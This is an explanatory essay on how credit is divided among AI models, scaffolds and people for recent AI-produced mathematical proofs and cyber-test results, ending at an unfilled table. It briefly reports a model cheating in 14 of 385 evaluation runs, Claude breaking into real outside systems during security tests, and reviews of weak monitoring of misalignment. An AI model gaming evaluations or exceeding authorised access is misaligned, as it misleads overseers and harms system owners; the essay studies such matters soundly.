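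### What a proof checker does and doesn't verify

Lean confirms that a theorem follows from a set of definitions, exactly as someone has written them both. It would accept the same file from a student, ten thousand agents or a person who had copied it, so a passing check doesn't show who found the proof.

People still have to read the definitions when Lean has checked a proof. OpenAI's September 2026 proof concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a fluid starting at rest can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time, while a smooth outside force pushes on it. Blowup would be easy to arrange if the force could itself become infinite. If the formal statement had left out the requirement that the force be smooth, Lean could have certified a proof of an easy, uninteresting theorem instead.

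OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists had a milder problem. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. These five outside experts wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues describe checking the definitions against the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean version against the informal one. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, a fault no proof checker could have detected.

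### Listing the human contributions in order

To work out what people did for a proof, a reader can go through the work in roughly the order it happened.

1. **Choice of problem.** Who decided to work on it, and why then? A rumour that someone else has solved a problem is already useful, because it makes a large budget look worth spending.
2. **Choice of variant.** Who picked the exact statement, and did anyone decide whether to try proving or disproving it?
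3. **Hints.** What mathematics did the prompts contain beyond the problem itself, such as a method or a related result?
4. **Redirection.** Who moved effort from one approach to another, or told the system to carry on after it had stopped?
5. **Selection.** How many problems and attempts came to nothing, and who picked the one to announce?
6. **Exposition.** Who turned the output into an argument that people can follow, and who checked that the formal theorem says what it should?
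7. **Earlier work.** Whose ideas does the proof use, and does the announcement name them?

The order helps because an early decision can make later help unnecessary. If an expert picks the one variant of a problem that a known method can solve, the model may need no hints, and the log of the run will then show no human help.

It also helps to note whether each contribution supplied mathematics or only decided where the effort went. Telling an agent to try a particular inequality supplies mathematics, while giving it another day only adds effort. Both can be decisive, but if a script could have done as well as the person, as with the extra day, the contribution is closer to scaffolding than to mathematics.

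### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the proof as "produced by an internal OpenAI system", but gives enough detail to fill in most of the list.

| Contribution | What happened, by OpenAI's account | Who or what did it |
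|---|---|---|
| Problem | On 1 September, researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had fallen, and tried a new model on all the open ones | Staff |
| Variant | Some groups of agents got versions A and B, which would give a proof that the flow stays smooth, and others got C and D, which would give a disproof | Staff |
| Hints | The Navier–Stokes agents received the system's solution to a related problem, about the Euler equations | Agents found it, and staff passed it on |
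| Redirection | Agents moved over from other problems, Codex pooled the groups' most useful insights, and a further trained version of the model replaced the first | Staff decided, and Codex did the pooling |
| Selection | Staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem after the Euler result | Staff |
| Exposition | OpenAI published a write-up and a Lean version, which took 17 more hours | GPT-6 Astra wrote and checked the Lean version |
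| Earlier work | The agents could read a cached copy of the internet | Mathematicians |

Read strictly, "an internal OpenAI system" covers the agents' derivation, their messages to one another, Codex's pooling and the Lean version. It leaves out the staff who chose the problems, handed out the variants, moved the agents and passed on the Euler result. The phrase fairly describes where the mathematics came from, but it doesn't fully explain why 10,000 agents were working on that problem with that hint.

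The agents switched to a newer version of the model partway through, and GPT-6 Astra did the formalisation, so no single model checkpoint solved the problem either.

The staff's choice of variants probably revealed little about which answer was right. Different groups worked on opposite answers, so nobody at OpenAI had to know. A mathematician has only one career and has to judge which answer to pursue, but OpenAI replaced that judgement with compute by paying to pursue both.

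Redirection looks more important. The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out a flow, so a blowup in one is a natural guide to the other. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find the Euler result. If they started at the same time as the Navier–Stokes agents, the Navier–Stokes agents had that result for only about the last 38 of their 88 hours. They solved the problem soon after getting it, but more agents had also joined them, and at some point they got a better model. We can't tell from one run which of these changes made the difference.

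### What the scale adds

The Navier–Stokes effort used around 10,000 agents at once and about 130 billion output tokens, over 900 times as many tokens as Carlini's agents used to write a C compiler. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison estimates that the 300 billion output tokens for all the attempted problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million, though OpenAI's own costs for an unreleased model may be quite different.

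The Euler result used about 1% as many agents as the Navier–Stokes proof, which suggests that the model could do remarkable mathematics without such a large budget. It is not known whether the model could have solved Navier–Stokes with 1,000 agents. The proof is therefore evidence of what this model can do with a budget of millions of dollars, and weaker evidence that a mathematician with a subscription will soon be able to do the same.

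Some of this was lost as the news spread. OpenAI's social media post credited "a group of agents, using an OpenAI next-generation model". Axios wrote that an internal model had produced the proof, which leaves out the scaffold. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* said "it wasn't a mathematician who came up with it". The best short version, in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, includes the people. It credits 10,000 autonomous agents "under their direction", where "their" refers to OpenAI's mathematicians.

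### Buckmaster's account and OpenAI's reply

The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating with Buckmaster privately. With a lot of help from Claude and Codex, they had proved blowup for the Euler equations under a smooth outside force. They had not solved any Millennium problem, but the inaccurate rumour was enough to redirect a large amount of computing power.

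According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. He says OpenAI already had a team on the problem but then turned to "forcing", the use of an outside force, which the magazine calls an often-ignored piece of the problem. He also says OpenAI first told him that its model had simply been given the problem statement, and that he learned of the size of the team, the easier practice problems and the enormous computing budget only later in the conversation.

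OpenAI's account, published two days later, describes the easier problems and the scale of the computing, but not the size of the team. If Buckmaster remembers the conversation correctly, the first attribution gave the model too much credit, and the published one was much better. He also has an interest, since his own priority was at stake, and he hadn't seen OpenAI's proof when he wrote.

OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem. It says it is unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) and KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) report a stronger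 statement, that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Those two months include August, when the pair made their breakthrough.

The proofs give mixed evidence. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told reporters that the company's Euler proof used totally different methods from the pair's. But Scientific American reports that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs.

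Earlier work could also explain the similarity, without a leak. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blowups with rough outside forces. Buckmaster credits them with the basic idea of the program and describes his work with Alpöge as extending it to smooth forces. OpenAI's agents could have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers in their cached copy of the internet, or learned the ideas in training.

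Buckmaster doubts that a model given only the problem statement would take the forced route within days. He may be right, but OpenAI says some groups of agents didn't have to choose that route, because staff assigned them versions C and D of the official problem, which allow an outside force. It is still unclear whether the rumour affected how OpenAI divided its agents between the variants once it had decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes.

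Whichever story is true, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa probably deserve a share of the credit, because the pair's method grew out of theirs and OpenAI's method resembles the pair's. The main text of OpenAI's announcement mentions "substantial work by mathematicians and AI researchers" and names Jean Leray, who worked on the equations in 1934, but not Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. Omitting them seems a clearer fault than using the word "system". Buckmaster's acknowledgement of them is more credible than most statements about credit, because it makes his own contribution look less original.

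### A result that came mostly from encouragement

Anthropic's August 2026 result on the Riemann zeta function involved much less direction. The function's zeros contain detailed information about the prime numbers, and the Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that the relevant ones all lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

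According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. This time it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half, ran thousands of numerical checks, and found the new bound. Most of Sumner's messages were variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself".

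Sumner chose the problem, but Claude in effect chose the variant, since nobody had asked for a better bound. Sumner's encouragement contained no mathematics, but it mattered because the work might have ended after 650 failures without it, and Anthropic thinks the messages helped Claude get past its initial scepticism. One test would be to replace Sumner with a script that sends "keep going" at every pause. If the script did as well, Anthropic could fairly move his share of the credit to the scaffold.

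The search used 31 million output tokens, roughly 1/4,000 of the Navier–Stokes total. It produced a smaller result, so the ratio doesn't show that Claude was more efficient at mathematics.

Earlier mathematicians contributed a great deal to the proof. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques that depended on assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Aryan, and later Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, showed how to use them without that assumption. Claude combined this work with a 2000 paper by Bombieri. Anthropic's post names all of these people and is a good model for crediting earlier work. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied the proof and wrote a shorter version for experts.

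The post is weaker on selection because it doesn't mention how many other hard problems Anthropic's staff had given Claude without success. It also flatters Claude by praising the "courage" of one step, which was an unusual choice of calculation.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

In November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, found with Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). This time an expert helped steer the work. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also lists initial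 strategies among the things people still supply.

Alpöge's experience gives a buyer less reason than the Sumner case does to expect such results without a mathematician. It doesn't show that his guidance was necessary, though, because nobody has reported how Claude does on the same problem with only encouragement.

Observers credited the proof in several ways. The newsletter Understanding AI titled its report *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), while Mowshowitz's title puts Claude first. Aaronson called it Anthropic's proof in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) and the "Alpöge/Anthropic" proof the next day in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). He was presumably just abbreviating, and a reader shouldn't look for a motive in every change of wording.

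PSI first writes that its research system "found a proof" of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which credits the system with the discovery. Later on the same page, it writes that "we found the proof with a research system we developed internally", which credits people and treats the system as their tool.

Outsiders also contributed to that result. Four Stanford researchers, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, had already solved a special case, according to 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026). PSI's system found the full proof on the third day of its run. The four researchers called it a major result and planned to write a more concise explanation for specialists, so people who knew the subject still had to make the proof easy to understand.

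### What each party gained from its wording

| Result | How its makers credited it | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | An internal OpenAI system | Interest in OpenAI's coming models |
| Euler with a smooth force | Buckmaster and Alpöge with AI help, extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's program | Priority for the pair, at some cost to their originality |
| Zeta function | Claude, encouraged by a non-mathematician | The impression that Claude's users need no expert |
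| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge guiding Claude, which then overtook him | Credit for both Alpöge and his employer's model |
| Aaronson-Ambainis | PSI's system, running an Anthropic model | Credit for the part that PSI built |

The laboratories and PSI credited what they had built, which fits their commercial interests. Alpöge gave credit away, but to a product of Anthropic, his employer. His remark therefore deserves a little less weight than the same remark from a mathematician with no stake in the company.

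OpenAI's wording also varied with the document. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI is the paper's author, but the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. The society calls the announcement a milestone partly because of how the paper came about, so it evidently valued the acknowledgement. The acknowledgement describes the work better than "produced by an internal OpenAI system", but more people will have read the announcement than the paper.

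Competition can sometimes provide a rough check on these attributions. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem in computer science. Aaronson reports that the two proofs give different numerical bounds, so the second probably wasn't a copy of the first. When two companies prove the same theorem with different models, scaffolds and staff, it is harder to argue that any one model, scaffold or team was essential. But companies hear about each other's work, and a company may start looking for a proof because of a rumour, so two results released on the same day may not be independent.

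### What mathematicians ask for

Mathematicians had set out rules for credit before most of these results appeared. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) ask authors to disclose their tools and computing resources in a section of each paper, to actively look for the sources behind a result, and to say so when they can't attribute it properly. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration.

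The declaration criticises companies for announcing results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper or the information that experts need. It argues that such announcements overstate the importance of automated tools and undervalue the people whose work made those tools possible. It also warns that the industry has "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what its products can do. OpenAI's and Anthropic's posts address some of these criticisms, since both companies published their proofs and token counts.

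Alper and colleagues also hold that credit and responsibility belong only to people. Like the rule that only a person can be an inventor, this makes sense for deciding who has to answer for a mistake, but it is less useful for explaining a result. If OpenAI had credited the Navier–Stokes proof to a few employees and left out the agents, readers would have understood less about how it was produced. The disclosure section would solve this if authors used it to describe what the system did.

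The Fields medallists' open letter, which came three days after OpenAI's announcement, is mostly about the later items on the list. Its 25 original signatories complain that companies rush out solutions with no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. They also warn of "severe attribution and plagiarism questions" (published in Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). Over 7,000 people had signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

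OpenAI's next large release, 372 results published at once on 6 October, gave the letter some support. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that some had Lean certificates but that hardly any human had yet understood any of the proofs. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for years. She found the proof's citations "often irrelevant and confusing". A long bibliography may therefore not show which ideas a proof used.

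The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accuses OpenAI of ignoring an advisory group on mathematics and AI, which had asked companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. Aaronson writes that OpenAI published the results on that group's recommendation. Both can be right, since the group could have opposed the testing and still preferred publication to secrecy once the results existed. The group's request matters for attribution because outsiders can't use an internal model to repeat the search.

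Some mathematicians disagreed with the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objects to its view that solving problems is only a means to understanding. He says many mathematicians, including him, care a great deal about solving them. He discloses contacts at OpenAI and early, free access to its models, but says he has not been paid. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies in *Proofs and Prompts* that a "village of mathematicians" may have to interpret an AI's proof, as already happens with some human proofs.

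Critics of the companies also have interests. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, admits in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that he and his colleagues fear for their jobs, which crediting people generously would help to protect. That is no reason to dismiss the letter. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months before, so he at least was not a long-standing opponent. The Yang–Mills committee, which accepted OpenAI's theorem, made the same complaint about missing credit.

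### Which records would settle the shares

Dated prompts would resolve much of the Navier–Stokes dispute by showing when staff assigned versions C and D, how many agents worked on each, and whether anyone mentioned an outside force after hearing the rumour. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. Anthropic published detailed transcripts of the zeta-function work, so readers can check how much of Sumner's input was encouragement.

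Logs of what the agents read would help establish the debt to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, too many to read, but someone could search them for the two names and the titles of their papers. If an agent opened one of those papers shortly before the decisive step, the debt would be clear. Finding nothing would be less informative, because the model could have learned the ideas in training. For the same reason, answering Buckmaster's question about his own drafts requires records of the training data. Those records would have to cover both versions of the model, including the one OpenAI brought in during the run.

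The failed runs would show how much the redirection mattered. Staff would deserve less credit for passing on the Euler result if some groups working on versions C and D had nearly finished before they received it, and more if every group had been stuck until then. The groups that tried to prove the opposite or worked on other Millennium problems would show how often a search on this scale fails.

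Cost records for each stage would show how much was spent on the successful group and how much on the alternatives, and would help in planning a rerun. Repeating the whole Navier–Stokes search would be expensive, but the Euler search took only about 5,000 agent-hours. If its agents produced tokens at the average rate of the Navier–Stokes agents, repeating it would cost about $37,000 at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The true cost is probably somewhat higher, because that average assumes all 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents ran for the full 88 hours, and some may have run for less time. For a few hundred thousand dollars, OpenAI could find out how often its system solves the Euler problem and whether an older model in the same scaffold can solve it.

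## Verifying an attribution from outside

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun its Euler search. How much an outsider can verify depends on what the developer lets them read and run. They may have only the published text, or they may also be able to use the public product, run the model in their own scaffold or the developer's, or read the full logs and talk to the staff.

### What each level of access can settle

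The published text shows what the developer credits and which details are missing. It can also establish that a result is real, as a Lean file does for a theorem. It can't establish how much of the credit belongs to the model, its tooling or people unless the developer includes a comparison, and then the reader has to trust the developer's numbers. Outsiders judging PSI's proof have only the published text.

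A public product lets people test the combined result on their own tasks. Occasionally someone also finds a hidden part, as when Fynn found Kimi K2.5 inside Composer 2. But a disappointing test could mean either that the developer exaggerated the claim or that it has updated the product since the announcement.

An outsider with access to the model, usually through a paid programming interface, can run it in a different scaffold. If the model still shows the ability, the developer's scaffold wasn't essential to it. Running each of a few models in the same two or three scaffolds is enough to compare the effects of model and scaffold, but it can't show how much the developer's own scaffold adds.

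Such a test gets harder to run fairly over time. Once a proof or a security flaw is public, later models may learn it in training, and agents can look it up. A fair rerun of the Aaronson-Ambainis search would need a model trained before November 2026 and cut off from the internet. Developers retire old models, so anyone who wants to recheck a discovery in two years needs the developer to keep the exact checkpoint.

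An outsider who also has the developer's scaffold can fill that gap, provided it is the scaffold used for the announced result. Codex is on sale, but the software that ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem is internal to OpenAI, and testing one would reveal little about the other.

Answering most questions about human contribution requires both logs and interviews. Logs may not record why an engineer chose one problem over another. Employees can explain that, although they may misremember and usually have a stake in the answer. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Someone auditing an attribution would need all of these as well as the logs.

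Someone who has read everything may still need to run an experiment, because a complete log of one run can't show whether a weaker model would have succeeded in the same scaffold.

Log searches can also easily miss incidents. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling files for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no other case as serious.

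An outsider's request for logs can be useful even before the outsider has read any. The same two-stage method could handle the 2.7 million messages from the Navier–Stokes run, but a developer's own model would be a poor judge of how much credit it deserves.

### Whose scaffold an evaluator should use

An evaluator that can run the model has to choose a scaffold. Using its own scaffold treats all the models alike, but may not get the best performance from any of them. The developer's scaffold may get more out of the model, but the score then mixes the developer's software with its model, and the evaluator may need the developer's help to run the scaffold.

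METR faced this choice in November 2025, when it tested OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated that the model, running in METR's own scaffold, would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes. With OpenAI's Codex as the scaffold, the estimate was under an hour. METR couldn't run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, but it expected Codex to do worse in a direct comparison, and suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different way of working.

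So a model doesn't always perform best with its developer's public scaffold. METR had also refined its main scaffold for tasks like these, which may have given that scaffold an advantage that wouldn't carry over to a customer's work.

OpenAI might still have had better techniques or tools in-house, so METR asked. OpenAI said that it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to "drastically improve performance", that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them.

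The word "drastically" doesn't rule out a technique that adds, say, 30%. It is hard to tell which way a misleading answer would lean, because a low score supports a finding of low risk and a high score helps sell the model. METR thought a different scaffold was unlikely to change its conclusion about risk, since that conclusion would hold even if the model could complete much longer tasks. Dividing credit between the model and the scaffold leaves less room for error.

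The score also depended on how METR treated a few runs and tasks. The model had cheated in 14 of 385 runs, and counting those as failures lowered the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28, but also raised the older GPT-5's score by a similar proportion, about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. Comparing two models in the same scaffold is often more reliable than either model's score, because many of the same errors affect both.

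Elicitation takes time as well. METR first received a version of the model on 4 November. On the 12th it learned that a bug might have affected the final version and that it should ideally repeat its tests. Two days later it sent OpenAI a preliminary report. Nothing suggests that OpenAI planned this, but a developer that controls the timetable can limit an evaluator's elicitation without hiding anything.

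An evaluator can avoid much of the dilemma by publishing scores from both the developer's scaffold and its own, with the budget and number of runs for each. It should also state who tuned each scaffold and for which tasks. If the developer's scaffold is unavailable, the evaluator's score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

### What private evidence changed in the reviews of Anthropic

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The section, from Anthropic's August report, covers the danger that its models might act against their developers' intentions. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, and attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. That attribution matters in practice because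 the main reason for the low risk could disappear with a more capable model.

Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version would therefore probably have given the monitoring too much credit. However, Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight, and they worked only from the internal report without checking the records behind it.

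In a second assessment, published in November, METR went much further, using extensive private data to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

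METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. I think METR is right. Anthropic's sentence was accurate, and Anthropic's doubts about the estimate partly justify the cautious wording, but a reader could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk was low.

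The public can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who trusts METR completely has to accept its interpretation of evidence that might support a different one.

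Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, it leaves out no redacted information important to its conclusions. This helps readers decide how far to rely on the published evidence.

### The UK government's test of the Astra models

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AISI published a test of OpenAI's latest models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted way in.

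*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The five hours in the title come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. That model's median was 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra's was 42.6 hours and $429.

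AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) lists conditions that made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

The missing safeguards and defenders limit what the result shows about public use and well-defended companies. The setup error matters more for credit because it did part of the attacker's work, for which neither the model nor its scaffold should get credit. At the median price, repeating GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs without the error would cost about $2,000.

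If all three models had the same scaffold, budget and starting access, none of this would explain why the new models succeeded and the old one didn't, and most of the credit for the improvement should go to the models. The perfect scores are slightly less impressive than they look, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty. Counting only finished runs could also overstate GPT-6 Astra's success rate if its other runs stopped because it was stuck, but not if they stopped because the servers failed.

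A test that records only whether a model breaks into a network will also make steady improvement look sudden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a large but less complete gain on the evaluator's own tests. On real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category. These results support crediting the newer model and make it less likely that the improvement was specific to AISI's network.

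AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability. One simulated network is weak evidence that a model can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems. But OpenAI also counts a model as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new strategy against hardened targets end to end, given only a high-level goal. The test is much better evidence of that ability, because AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools. The extra starting access weakens this evidence a little.

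### What evaluators have to gain

Evaluators of unreleased models need the developer's permission to test them, and often to publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and changed none of METR's conclusions. It also warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

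Anthropic has since given METR much more access. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, though Anthropic can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

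Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison of METR to a bank regulator because a bank can't dismiss its regulator, whereas Anthropic can dismiss METR at any time. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees and acknowledges that some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR refuses cash from these companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money.

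The argument about funding is weaker. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's money through the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits having no proof.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR can probably meet the financial part of this standard. The operational part is harder, because no one can test a closed model without its developer's cooperation.

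METR's best reply is its record of publishing disagreements. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the report. For the four-company report, METR says participants could decide which private evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. These are real safeguards, but METR agreed with Anthropic in both autumn reviews that the risk was low. A harder test will come when an evaluator concludes that a model is too dangerous to release and the developer wants to release it.

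Evaluators also benefit from striking results. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, announced on X that the models "blew through" the new tests. He admitted that AISI had expected the network to last much longer, which makes it less likely that AISI designed it to generate headlines easily.

An evaluator's desire for attention can conflict with its need for access, since an embarrassing finding may bring publicity but also mean the evaluator isn't invited back. When a model turns out to be spectacularly capable, announcing it serves both interests and may please the developer too. A second evaluator is most needed when a finding suits everyone involved, which is why Irregular's results are useful here.

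### Four remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Cost | What it would reveal | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published reference scaffold | Low, but someone has to keep it up to date | How models compare under the same conditions | What the developer's own scaffold adds |
| Required crossed tests | Hundreds of dollars for a small benchmark, thousands for long tasks | The model's share, the scaffold's share and their interaction | Hints and other human help |
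| Deposited logs | Storage, removal of private data and a lot of searching | Hints, retries, failed runs and changes of direction | What the model learned in training, and what another scaffold would have done |
| Audits with protected access | High, in staff, security and the developer's time | Potentially all of the above, if the auditor can also run tests | Much of the evidence, from everyone except the auditor |

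Crossed tests, which run each model in each scaffold, look like the best value for checking claims about products. On Zero Energy, testing two Astra models in two scaffolds, with 12 runs of each pairing, would cost about $14,000 at the published medians, assuming the second scaffold costs as much to run as the first. This is small compared with the cost of spending five months building the network. A reference scaffold would be a natural choice for one of the two, as long as it doesn't go out of date, as the standard CORE-Bench scaffold may have.

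Verifying credit for a discovery requires logs, because disputes are usually about who supplied an idea. The logs don't have to be public. On the day of an announcement, a developer could publish a hash of the complete log, as Anthropic did with its reports of security flaws, and show the log to an auditor if a dispute arose. The hash wouldn't prove that the log was complete, so the auditor would still have to compare the log with billing records or the number of agents.

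Every auditor who holds private material is another target for thieves. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents that METR considered near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, and has since spent more on security.

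Expert audits have a deeper problem if the public receives only a judgement. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop out of opaque judgements, and that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature while companies seldom make structured claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but an auditor also can't confirm "our model did it" without first deciding what it means. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face has an interest in this because it is discussing work as an evaluator with Anthropic, but her point is sound.

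Governments have started to support outside checks, though not specifically of attribution. In the United States, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic signed it and cites the pledge alongside its arrangement with METR. The pledge leaves open which scaffold an auditor will use and what it may publish, and it is weaker than the European Commission's legal power to demand access to a model.

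The UK government does some of the testing itself through AISI, part of its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI's published methods are a useful model for other testers. Its report on Claude Mythos Preview states that some models had ten runs at up to 100 million tokens and others only five, so readers can see which averages are less certain. AISI could measure how much the scaffold contributes by adding a second scaffold to such tests.

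### How to state a verdict

A verdict should treat whether the result is real and what deserves the credit as separate questions, because the evidence for one may be far stronger than for the other. It should also include the comparison it is based on and the test that could overturn it. The left-hand column below can serve as a template.

| | Zero Energy | Aaronson-Ambainis proof |
|---|---|---|
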